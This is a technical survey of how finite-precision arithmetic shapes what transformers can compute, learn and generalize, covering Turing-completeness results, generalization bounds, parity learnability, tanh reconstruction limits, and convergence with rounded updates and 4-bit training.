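AC0 and TC0 are too coarse to show the effect of a single bit. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) shows this effect with the equality function, which tests whether two strings of m bits are identical.

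They consider a transformer with one layer and one attention head, where each token contributes a single number to the weighted sum. For every p, they prove that such a transformer can test whether two strings of m = 2p − 1 bits each are equal using p-bit fixed-point arithmetic, but not using p − 1 bits. The result depends on a particular arrangement of the input, with some extra tokens, and assumes that the first string, read as a binary number, is never larger than the second.

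The impossibility proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together. Suppose Alice has the string y and Bob has z. Attention computes a fraction whose numerator sums each token's value times its exponentiated attention score, and whose denominator sums the exponentiated scores. Alice can add up her tokens' part of each sum and send Bob the two totals, and Bob can finish the calculation.

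If p = 4, the strings have 7 bits. With 3-bit numbers, Alice's two totals contain 6 bits, so she can send at most 64 different messages. There are 128 possible strings, so two different strings must produce the same message. If y is the larger of the two and y′ the smaller, the transformer gives the same answer for (y, y) as for (y′, y), and one of those answers is wrong.

With 4-bit numbers, Chakrabarti and colleagues use the numerator to compare the first four bits of the strings and the denominator to compare the last three. For the denominator, they flip every bit in that part of y and add the result to the same part of z. If both parts are 101, the sum is 010 + 101, or 2 + 5 = 7. If the part from z is larger, the sum exceeds 7, the largest number in the format, and a later step can detect the overflow.

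Floating-point arithmetic complicates the construction. A number's value grows exponentially with its stored exponent, and softmax then takes the exponential of that value, so the sums easily overflow. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore encode several bits of a string in each token instead of one bit. The resulting threshold is exact for a simplified attention without the exponential, and nearly exact for softmax.

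They also trained one-layer models with two heads in float32 and then rounded them. A layer with H heads that each pass on d numbers can't test equality for strings longer than H(d + 1)p bits. The table compares this limit with the models' measured accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Format | Longest strings the bound allows | Accuracy, 15-bit strings | Accuracy, 100-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
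| INT12 | 120 bits | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| INT8 | 80 bits | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| INT6 | 60 bits | 86.5% | 71.2% |
| INT4 | 40 bits | 72.4% | 58.7% |

Accuracy falls at lower precision, but the bound is a poor guide to where this happens. INT8 does well on 100-bit strings, even though the bound rules out computing equality exactly at that length, because a model can be right about most pairs without doing so. INT4 does badly even on 15-bit strings, where the bound allows exact computation. Training with simulated rounding barely helped, raising INT4 accuracy on 100-bit strings to 59.7%.

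Chakrabarti and colleagues' theorem covers a single layer, and nobody knows how to prove a similar threshold for several layers, so their suggestion that it explains why quantization lowers scores on language benchmarks goes too far. The limit is also high at realistic sizes. One head that passes on 128 numbers of 4 bits each could compare strings of up to 516 bits before the limit applied.

### Are transformers Turing complete?

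A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a program with unlimited memory. A class of systems is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some system in the class computes the same outputs on inputs of every length. Many papers claim that transformers are Turing complete when they use chain of thought, which means writing intermediate steps before answering. These steps let a transformer store partial results as text and read them back, whereas a transformer that answers immediately can only use the computation in its fixed number of layers.

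What a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens of reasoning it generates. For an input of length n, about log n tokens leave it within AC0 at constant precision and within TC0 at logarithmic precision. If, at logarithmic precision, the number of tokens can grow polynomially with n and attention averages only the highest-scoring positions, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can simulate any Turing machine.

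In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object to calling a result Turing completeness if the precision or the context window (the text a model can read at once) grows with the input. Each input length then uses a different model, just as each length needs a different circuit. Almost all the work they surveyed lets the window grow, and most of it lets precision grow too. One of these papers, *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), proves that a single transformer can compute any computable function if it receives a suitable prompt, but acknowledges that real models have a bounded window.

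Transformers don't need growing precision to be Turing complete if their context window can grow. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep both the number of parameters and the bits per parameter constant, and use the window as a queue. The oldest token holds the next symbol from the simulated machine's memory, and the newest holds the machine's current state. From these two, the transformer computes the next token and adds it to the queue, and the oldest token drops out.

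A transformer with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. It may have to generate a lot of text, because simulating one step of the machine can take a full pass through the queue. A program that takes 1,000 steps and uses 100 memory cells could need on the order of 100,000 tokens. The construction also uses attention that selects only the highest-scoring position, and a positional encoding that must change with the window's length because it marks the oldest token.

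*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies transformers that use ordinary softmax and round both activations and attention weights. These transformers can simulate Turing machines if their depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. If the model regularly summarizes its reasoning, its size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the memory used, not of the running time.

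### Why one finite-precision transformer is not enough

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single fixed transformer with RoPE and finite precision isn't Turing complete, even with unlimited context and chain of thought.

The proof uses problems in which repeating part of the input always changes the answer, such as the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1. Suppose the arithmetic keeps q decimal places and cannot represent any number above 10^q.

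1. The rounded rotation angles repeat after some number of positions, C.
2. Compare two very long sums, one with C more copies of "+ 1" than the other. In the longer one, each extra token has the same vector and the same rotation as more than 10^(2q) other tokens.
3. If the exponential for an extra token rounds to zero, the token has no effect. Otherwise it is at least 10^-q, and so are those of its many matches. Together they add up to more than 10^q, so softmax's denominator overflows to infinity in both sums and all the weights become zero.
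4. Either way, attention gives the same output for both sums. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the transformer writes the same next token, then the same one after that, and finally the same answer.

With two decimal places, for instance, the smallest positive number is 0.01 and the largest is 100, so 10,001 matching tokens are enough to cause an overflow.

This result does not contradict Li and Wang, whose positional encoding changes with the length of the window, but it does depend on the rules of arithmetic. Qiao and colleagues round π and the rotation speeds, which makes the angles repeat. Jerad and colleagues assume exact angles and round only the resulting sines and cosines, so the rotations never repeat. A bfloat16 total can also stop growing at 256 instead of overflowing. The theorem therefore covers one well-defined kind of finite precision, and each deployed format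 would need its own version of the proof.

Some of the difficulty remains even in exact real arithmetic. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one earlier token in an input of length n changes the final scores of an L-layer transformer by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. A single digit can change the answer to a sum, but its effect on the scores shrinks towards zero as the input grows. The transformer therefore can't keep the correct token's score ahead of the others by a fixed margin at every length. In a fixed number format, the digit's effect on the scores will eventually be smaller than one rounding step.

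### External memory

A model with a fixed window and fixed precision can still be part of a more powerful system. Cui and colleagues show that the system's power depends on how it handles text that no longer fits in the window.

| Treatment of text beyond the window | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Summarize it within the window | At most a finite automaton |
| Keep it in a queue and add each new token at the end | A Turing machine with memory proportional to the input length |
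| Read and write an external memory | Turing complete |

A finite automaton cannot, for example, check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. Qiao and colleagues also prove that agents built from finite-precision transformers are Turing complete if they have external memory and a few simple tools.

The paper tests this idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. GLM-4.5-Air answered 72.9% correctly in a single response. It answered 83.4% correctly when it worked as an agent, choosing and carrying out one operation at a time while a program kept track of the expression. This supports breaking long calculations into steps, but it provides little evidence about precision because the expressions were far too short to cause the overflow in the proof.

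### What this says about a model with a finite context

Every deployed model has a maximum context, so a lookup table could in principle cover all its inputs. These asymptotic theorems therefore can't prove that a particular model fails at parity on 1,000 symbols. Being a finite automaton is also not much of a restriction in practice, since a window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 1.56 million bits, and every physical computer is a finite automaton in the same sense.

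If a theorem shows that no fixed transformer recognizes a language at every length, a model that succeeds on short strings must be using a method that fails at some longer length. The theorem doesn't give that length, but it is a reason to test on longer inputs than the model saw in training, or to have the model write out its steps.

The precision regime that best describes a real model depends on both its number format and its context length. A float32 total can count ones exactly up to 2^24, about 16.8 million, so for a context of a million tokens, float32 sums behave as they would under logarithmic precision, and TC0 is the more relevant limit. A bfloat16 total counts reliably only to 256, so if a model adds in that format, the restrictions of constant precision can appear within a page of text.

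## What does precision do to results about learning and generalization?

Expressivity theorems show that suitable weights exist. Learning theory studies whether an algorithm can find them from data, and whether a network that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Finite precision makes this second problem, generalization, easier, because a computer can store only finitely many networks.

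### Counting the networks

A network with d weights of b bits each has at most 2^(db) possible settings. Suppose it trains on m examples, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs it will see later. The generalization gap is the difference between its error rate on the training examples and its error rate on new inputs. A bound on the gap takes three steps:

1. Fix one network before looking at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, says that its gap exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²).
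2. Training chooses the network after looking at the data, so the bound must hold for every setting at once. The probability that any of them has a gap above ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2^(db) × 2e^(−2mε²).
3. Set this sum equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

gap ≤ √((db ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

For 10,000 weights, 10 million examples and 95% confidence, the gap between the error rates on training examples and new inputs is at most about 0.053 with 8-bit weights and 0.105 with 32-bit weights. At that confidence, an 8-bit network that gets 4% of its training examples wrong will get at most about 9.3% of new inputs wrong.

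Step 2 fails for real-valued weights because the sum would have infinitely many terms. Other bounds work for infinite classes, based on how many ways a class can label a set of points, but they are harder to prove.

The bound also needs no correction for rounding, because it holds for any finite set of functions, including deployed networks with their rounding errors. The training error must be measured in the environment where the network will run. If a developer might pick any of 1,000 environments after training, there are 1,000 times as many functions to count. This is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to the 80,000 bits of weights, so the bound hardly changes.

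### From counting to compression

The simple count gives no useful bound for large models. With 10 million examples and 8-bit weights, the bound reaches 1 at about 3.6 million weights, where it is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound also gets worse with every added weight, whereas in practice larger models often generalize better.

Step 2 treats all settings alike, and a better bound favours networks with short descriptions. Choose a code before seeing the data, in which no description is the beginning of another. Then give a network whose description takes ℓ bits a share δ × 2^(−ℓ) of the failure probability. These shares add up to at most δ, and the same argument gives

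gap ≤ √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

A network with a billion weights that compresses to 80,000 bits has the same bound as the small network above. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes two ways researchers have shortened the code since 2019: training fewer parameters and quantizing them.

Language models raise two further problems. Their usual loss has no upper limit, and the tokens in a document are not independent. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024. They used extreme compression and smoothed the predictions, which limits the loss. Their bounds treated each document as one example. Later work used an inequality for dependent sequences to count each token as an example. *Compute-Optimal LLMs* shortens the model's description by quantizing the weights to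 4 bits with GPTQ.

Even at 4 bits per weight, storing every weight can take many bits relative to a fixed amount of data. For a model trained on 2 billion tokens, the weights take 0.2 bits per token if the model has 100 million weights and 2 bits per token if it has a billion. If the formula above applied directly to tokens, this increase would raise the limit on the gap from 26% to 83% of the loss's range.

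*Requential Coding* (2026) avoids this by encoding a model through self-generated training data instead of rounded weights. For models trained on one pass through 2 billion tokens, both its bounds and the actual test loss improve as the models get larger. Quantization bounds were competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data, even though the comparison favoured them by assuming that rounding the weights did not reduce accuracy.

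*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that this kind of bound covers the compressed model and may not hold for the original. That matters if the original is in use, but for a developer who deploys the quantized model, the bound covers the deployed network.

### Generalizing to longer inputs

Finite precision can also give a guarantee about inputs longer than any in the training data. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study the constant-precision transformers of Li and Cotterell, which have no positional encoding. They assume that one of these transformers, the teacher, computes the target function, and that the trained model, the student, is at least as large as the teacher and fits every training example.

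The first part of the result is a counting argument. A network with an error rate above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). A network with d weights of b bits each has 2^(db) possible settings. Summing the bound over all of them shows that about db ln 2/ε examples are enough to make it unlikely that any setting with an error rate above ε fits every example. For 10,000 weights of 8 bits and an error rate of 1%, that is about 5.5 million examples.

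Henry and colleagues improve on this for a learner that draws weights at random until they fit the data, an idealized stand-in for gradient descent. Many settings of a large student's weights compute the same function as a simple teacher, so the learner tends to draw one of them. The number of examples needed for each layer therefore grows with the student's width times the teacher's width, instead of with the square of the student's width.

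The second part is that if two of these transformers agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on every string. Li and Cotterell showed that such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. An automaton that compares the student with the teacher also never returns to a state it has left, so if it can reach a disagreement at all, it can do so in a limited number of moves. Some short string therefore reveals the difference. The guarantee can disappear at higher precision. For transformers whose precision grows with the input, Henry and colleagues cite a proof that no computable formula for C works in general.

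Training on strings barely longer than C is inefficient, because few random strings that short visit all the relevant states. With two symbols and a C of 20, the bound requires about a million times as many examples at length 20 as it would for very long strings, but less than twice as many at length 40.

Henry and colleagues tested these predictions by training float32 transformers with Adam on three families of tasks, and checked some of them on strings five times as long as the training strings. Tasks that needed a larger teacher required more and longer examples, as predicted, while the student's size made little difference. The experiments support the general pattern but provide little evidence about precision. The numerical bounds are far too large to use, because in the worst case C must grow at least in proportion to the number of values in the format, and float32 has about four billion.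 Henry and colleagues leave open whether strong quantization would give realistic bounds.

### Learning from samples and learning from averages

All these bounds assume that training has already found a network that fits the data. Coarse arithmetic can make it harder for gradient descent to find one.

Learning theorists distinguish two kinds of access to data. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the algorithm receives individual labelled examples and can process them in any way. In statistical-query (SQ) learning, the algorithm chooses a function of the input and label with values between −1 and 1, and receives only the function's average over the population, to within an error of τ.

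Parity separates the two. Each input has n random bits, and the label is 1 if the number of ones within some hidden subset of positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. A PAC learner can treat every example as an equation. Suppose n is 3 and the inputs 001, 011 and 110 all have the label 1. The first example shows that position 3 is in the subset, the second then shows that position 2 is not, and the third that position 1 is. In general, slightly more than n random examples are usually enough, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly.

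Averages give almost no information about the correct subset, because the parity of a wrong subset matches the label exactly half the time. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if answers can be off by τ, one query can test at most about 1/τ² subsets, while n positions have 2^n possible subsets. With 100 positions and an error of 0.001, that is at most about a million subsets out of roughly 10^30. An SQ learner therefore needs either exponentially many queries or answers with exponentially small error.

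A gradient in training is also an average, taken over a batch of examples. What gradient descent can learn may therefore depend on how accurately that average is computed.

### The precision of the gradient

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, work out this dependence. In their model, each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the learner sees it rounded to a multiple of ρ, the gradient precision. The rounding error can be as large as 3ρ/4. For batches of B examples, they prove two main results:

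- If Bρ < 1/8, gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any sample-based learning method, including Gaussian elimination.
- If Bρ² > C log(Td/η), it can do no more than an SQ learner whose answers have an error of up to ρ/8. Here T is the number of steps, d the number of weights, η a small allowance for extra error, and C an unspecified constant.

The first result holds because one example changes a batch average by 1/B. If a batch has 100 examples and the learner asks what fraction of them have a one in the first position, the true answer is a multiple of 0.01. An answer of 0.373 with an error below 0.005 must mean exactly 37 examples. The learner can use such counts to extract a single example:

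1. It counts the examples in a batch whose first bit is one, and picks one or zero at random in proportion to the counts.
2. In a new batch, it looks only at examples that start with the chosen bit, and picks the second bit in the same way.
3. It continues until exactly one example in a batch matches the bits chosen so far. The averages for the remaining positions then reveal the rest of that example.

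The learner can collect as many random examples as it needs this way. The method fails when rounding is coarse. A batch average typically differs from the population average by about 1/√B. Once this difference is well below ρ, the rounded gradient could equally have been computed from the whole population, so it carries no usable information about individual examples.

The next table applies the two conditions to three values of ρ.

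| Gradient precision ρ | Can simulate any sample-based method if B is below | No more than SQ if B exceeds C log(Td/η) times |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-8 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 2^-11 | 256 | 4.2 million |
| 2^-24 | 2.1 million | 2.8 × 10^14 |

The theorems leave a wide gap between the two limits. At precisions of 2^-8 and 2^-11, a batch of 1,000 examples probably falls in that gap, so the theorems do not establish what gradient descent can learn there. In exact arithmetic, ρ is zero and the first condition holds for every batch size, so a theorem that assumes exact gradients can overstate what gradient descent is able to learn on a real machine.

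Similar limits apply when every step uses the whole training set. To simulate any method that uses m examples, the precision ρ must be below 1/(8m). For 10 million examples, this takes 27 bits, three more than a float32 significand has.

The comparison with real formats is only approximate, because ρ is a fixed step on a scale from −1 to 1, while floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. A small average can still be inaccurate in floating point, though, because large terms can cancel when it is computed.

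### When the gradient rounds to zero

Rounding gradients too coarsely can prevent gradient descent from changing the weights at all. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, consider gradient descent that rounds every entry of the population gradient to the nearest multiple of Δ. If every entry of the initial gradient is smaller than Δ/2 in absolute value, the whole gradient rounds to zero, so the weights stay the same at every step and the algorithm returns the initial network.

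This is the usual outcome for parity. Averaged over all hidden subsets, the squared length of the initial gradient is at most G²N/2^n, where N is the number of weights and G limits how fast the network's output changes as the weights change. With n = 100 positions, a million weights and G = 10, any Δ above about 5 × 10^-11 is too coarse, and for at least three quarters of the subsets training ends with a loss of almost 1, no better than a network that always outputs zero.

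Random noise in the gradient keeps the weights moving but does not necessarily help. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove a similar result for noisy gradient descent when the learning rate is small and the number of steps is not exponentially large. Their noise is independent of the data, but the construction of Abbe and colleagues exploits the randomness of small batches, which comes from the examples themselves.

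The argument carries over only partly to floating point. Float16 rounds values below about 3 × 10^-8 to zero, but float32 can represent numbers down to about 10^-45. In float32, the computed gradient would more likely consist of rounding errors than of zeros, which is no more useful for finding the subset. (A weight can also fail to change because the update is too small relative to the weight, which is a different problem.)

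### Does this explain what training finds hard?

Neural networks are hard to train on parity in practice, but limited precision is probably not the main reason. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that statistical query (SQ) lower bounds rely on an adversary who chooses the errors in the averages. Ordinary gradient descent has no such adversary, so the bounds do not apply to it directly.

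SQ theory also can't show that a single known function, such as the parity of all n bits, is hard to learn, because a learner could output it without making any queries. Yet gradient methods learn that function no more easily than the parity of a smaller subset. Some property of ordinary networks and their training must therefore make parity hard at any precision.

The positive theorem is just as far from practice. The network that simulates Gaussian elimination has a whole program built into its architecture and starting weights, and nobody would train such a network for an ordinary task. Real data also contain errors, and Gaussian elimination fails if some labels are wrong. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm learns noisy parity in subexponential time, which is much slower than solving the noiseless equations.

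Changing the training data can matter far more than adding bits. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that parity is hard to learn from averaged gradients when the model sees only inputs and final labels, but that a transformer can learn it efficiently when the training data also includes intermediate steps. This is probably because each step combines only two values, so there are few candidate pairs and an averaged gradient can identify the right one.

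Low-precision training also suggests that language models don't depend on extracting individual examples from high-precision gradients. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra in 4-bit precision barely changed its loss, which would be surprising if they did. This evidence is only indirect, because an average loss could hide the failure of a rare skill.

### Functions that samples cannot reveal

Finite precision can also limit learning when computing time is unlimited. In *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) ask how many outputs of an unknown network a learner must see to reconstruct it. The network uses the activation function tanh, a smooth curve from −1 to 1. The learner can use randomness and choose each input based on earlier outputs.

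Their proof hides the network's behaviour in a small region:

1. Build a tanh network that is large inside a tiny cube of inputs and decays so quickly outside it that its values fall below the machine's threshold and round to zero.
2. Make more than 2m such networks, with cubes that do not overlap.
3. A learner that sees m values can hit at most m of the cubes. For more than half the networks it sees only zeros, exactly as it would for a network that is zero everywhere.

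The first step requires rounding because tanh networks are real-analytic, so one that is exactly zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. In exact arithmetic, almost any sample would reveal the bump through a tiny nonzero value. ReLU networks can be exactly zero over whole regions, and earlier work proved similar limits for them without assuming finite precision.

The worst-case error shrinks no faster than m^(−1/p), where m is the number of samples, until m grows exponentially with the size of the network. Here p determines how the errors at different inputs are combined. For the root-mean-square error, p is 2, so halving the error takes at least four times as many samples. For the largest error at any input, p is infinite, so more samples do not help. In one example, the networks have 15 inputs, 12 layers of up to 45 neurons, and weights no larger than 2, and the machine rounds values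 below 10^-69 to zero. Even 10^71 samples then leave a worst-case error of at least 0.49.

A threshold of 10^-69 is realistic for float64, which can represent much smaller numbers, but the construction doesn't depend on such tiny values. Adding a constant to the output moves the comparison from zero to a number near 1, where float64 has a relative precision of only about 10^-16. More bits would not make learning practical. In the example, the samples from two different networks can differ by as little as 2 × 10^-69, so exact reconstruction would be extremely sensitive to errors in the data.

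This result only weakly limits ordinary training. It applies to a learner that must succeed on every network in the class, including ones designed to hide a bump, and is most severe if a mistake at a single input counts as failure. A network that missed the bump would still be right on nearly all inputs. The theorem is more relevant to audits of untrusted networks, because no practical number of queries can rule out different behaviour in a narrow region.

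### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, prove a limit that remains however many digits the algorithm uses. They study how to recover an unknown vector x, such as an image, from a smaller number of measurements y ≈ Ax, as in MRI scanning. A standard approach is to find the x that fits the measurements and has the smallest sum of absolute values. The matrix A usually contains numbers such as cosines, which a computer can't store exactly, so the training algorithm works with approximations to A and y, which are available to any finite accuracy.

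For every whole number K of at least 3, there is a class of such problems for which accurate networks exist, but:

- no algorithm can produce a network accurate to K digits for every problem in the class, and no randomized algorithm can do so with a probability above one half;
- some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but any such algorithm may need arbitrarily much training data;
- some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data.

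The problems are well conditioned by the standard measures, and the barrier applies to every network architecture.

A two-variable problem shows how this can happen. Suppose we want to minimize |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1. The solution is close to (1, 0) if a₁ is slightly larger and close to (0, 1) if a₂ is. Once we know which is larger, it is easy to write down a network that gives the right answer.

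But suppose both numbers are 1.000… to as many digits as the algorithm reads. The algorithm must eventually stop and produce a network, and the unread digits could still make either number the larger one. Any answer it gives is at least 0.7 away from one of the two possible solutions. If the right-hand side of the equation is 0.001 instead of 1, these distances shrink by a factor of 1,000, so the barrier can occur at any decimal place.

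In *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook illustrates the theorem numerically with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. The target was an error of at most 0.1, but one type of trained network had an error of 0.30 and another 0.26. Improving the accuracy of the input data from 2^-10 to 2^-30 changed each error by at most 0.0001. These results match the theorem's prediction, though a few training runs cannot prove that no algorithm would succeed.

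The barrier depends on A barely distinguishing two very different candidates, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) above. The preprint version, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, gives a condition that rules this out for vectors with few large entries, and proves that suitable random sampling schemes for image recovery satisfy the condition with high probability. When it holds, an algorithm can compute networks whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the measurement noise and how far the image departs from the assumed sparsity.

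## Do guarantees about training survive rounded updates?

A convergence theorem guarantees less than the learning results above. It shows that training approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, but not that the network at that point performs well.

Let F(x) be the training loss for weights x, and g its gradient. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L repeatedly replaces x with x − g/L, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. In exact arithmetic, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/2L. The loss starts at F₀ and cannot fall below its minimum, F*, so over T steps

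average ‖g‖² ≤ 2L(F₀ − F*)/T.

The proof needs an exact gradient and an exact subtraction. A machine rounds the gradient, then rounds again when it stores the new weights. If r stands for the combined error, the machine computes x − (g + r)/L. The guaranteed decrease becomes (‖g‖² − ‖r‖²)/2L, and the bound becomes

average ‖g‖² ≤ 2L(F₀ − F*)/T + average ‖r‖².

The first term still shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. It leaves an error floor.

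### Updates that disappear

If rounding returns every weight to its old value, then r = −g and the guaranteed decrease is zero. This happens easily in bfloat16, where the numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so 1 + 0.0001 rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates leave the weight at 1 instead of moving it to 1.1. Updates can be lost this way even when the gradient is exact, unlike in the parity case, where the gradient itself rounds to zero.

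Learning rates used in practice are in this range. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) lists a default rate of 0.00012 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. The optimizer Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate or less per step. In bfloat16, an update of 0.00012 has no effect on any weight larger than 1/32.

The usual remedy is to keep a main copy of the weights in float32. Float32 numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, so the small updates accumulate in the main copy. After each step, the software rounds the main copy to bfloat16 for the matrix multiplications. In the example, the bfloat16 copy stays at 1 for 39 steps and jumps to 1.0078 on the 40th. The main copy takes four more bytes of memory per weight.

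### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding avoids the stall without a main copy. If x lies between neighbouring machine numbers a and b, it is rounded up to b with probability (x − a)/(b − a) and down to a otherwise, so the average result is exactly x. In the example, 1.0001 becomes 1.0078 with probability 0.0128, so a thousand updates cause about 13 jumps and move the weight by 0.1 on average.

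Stochastically rounding x to one of its neighbors a and b adds noise with variance (x − a)(b − x), which is at most a quarter of the squared spacing. For x = 1.0001, the standard deviation is 0.00088, almost nine times the update of 0.0001. Over a thousand updates, the standard deviation of the accumulated error grows to about 0.028, well below the total movement of 0.1.

Very small updates remain a problem with stochastic rounding. Ozkara and colleagues consider a weight that starts at 0, where the next machine number is 1. It receives two updates of ½, followed by updates of a tiny size ε. In exact arithmetic, the weight reaches 1 in two steps. With stochastic rounding, it is still at 0 after two steps a quarter of the time, and then takes another 1/ε steps on average to reach 1. They therefore used at least twice the default learning rates.

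The table gives some of their results as perplexity, where lower is better. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

| Model | bfloat16, round-to-nearest | bfloat16 with float32 main copy | bfloat16, stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 350 million parameters | 16.38 | 14.45 | 14.07 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 11.81 | 10.48 | 10.46 |
| GPT-Neo, 6.7 billion | 11.64 | 10.11 | 10.05 |

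Round-to-nearest clearly harms training, but stochastic rounding has only a small advantage over keeping a float32 main copy of the weights, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 20 billion tokens. On that model, stochastic rounding was 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's automatic mixed precision, but only 1.03 times as fast as a leaner mixed-precision method. It also requires every GPU with a copy of the model to use the same random numbers for its updates, or the copies drift apart.

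### What the convergence theorems require

Ozkara and colleagues prove bounds for a simplified Adam without momentum. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and a setting called β₂ controls how slowly that average changes. Let d be the number of weights, Δ the widest spacing between neighbouring machine numbers, R a limit on each gradient entry, and α the learning rate. When β₂ is close to 1, rounding the weights adds approximately these floors to the bound on the average squared gradient:

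- Stochastic rounding: RdΔL.
- Round-to-nearest: 2RdΔL + √(1 − β₂) × d(RΔ + LΔ²)/α.

The last term grows as the learning rate falls, as expected when updates stall. But both expressions are upper bounds, so the smaller one does not prove that stochastic rounding ends closer to a solution. Adam's bound also has a floor in exact arithmetic. At the common setting β₂ = 0.95, this floor is more than 90% of dR², which the squared gradient cannot exceed anyway. The theorem helps show which errors matter, but it guarantees almost nothing about an actual run.

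*A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (Tang, Li and Zou, 2025) allows rounding in the gradients and the optimizer's stored averages too. It also covers Muon, a newer optimizer that keeps the directions in a momentum matrix but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. Both optimizers converge at the same rate as in exact arithmetic if the relative rounding errors shrink fast enough as the number of steps, T, grows. The table shows how many significand bits these conditions require for a million steps, ignoring unspecified constants.

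| What the machine rounds | Adam: error allowed | Adam: bits | Muon: error allowed | Muon: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 1/T² | 40 | 1/√T | 10 |
| Gradients | 1/T | 20 | 1/√T | 10 |
| Momentum | 1/T | 20 | 1/√T | 10 |
| Average of squared gradients | 1/T² | 40 | not used | – |

Adam is more sensitive because it divides by the square root of a rounded average. The precision required for the weights falls to about 20 bits if they stay bounded, but bfloat16 has only 8. A float32 main copy does not help here, because the theorem already assumes an exact one.

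With a fixed number of bits, training is only guaranteed to get close to a point where the gradient is zero. In the bound for Muon, one term is proportional to 1/(ηT) and another to q(1 + ηT), where η is the learning rate, T the number of steps and q the relative rounding error. More training shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so the bound can't reach zero. If momentum is exact, the bound's minimum is roughly proportional to √q, so halving it takes two more bits.

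Tang and colleagues leave open why moderate fixed precision works so well in practice. Their analysis also assumes that arithmetic on the rounded numbers is exact and never overflows or underflows.

### Pretraining in 8 and 4 bits

Large models train successfully at much lower precision than these theorems require. According to *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 was the first model to use FP8 training with block scales successfully at 671 billion parameters.

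*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports evidence for 4-bit training up to 25 trillion tokens. The table adds two recent comparisons to NVIDIA's results. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) tests an improved recipe on two models, and *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) simulates 4-bit arithmetic on AMD hardware.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss | Compared with |
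|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 12B model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then just above 1.5% at the end | FP8 |
| Nemotron-H | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | bfloat16 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | bfloat16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.2% | bfloat16 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average | bfloat16 continuations |

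The figure for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is less direct than the others. NVIDIA switched copies of the run to bfloat16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion, instead of training a bfloat16 version from the start. This comparison would miss any damage that 74 billion tokens of training in bfloat16 cannot undo.

A small excess loss often has little effect on test scores. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%, though the 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to 8 bits late in training improved the loss but not the test scores.

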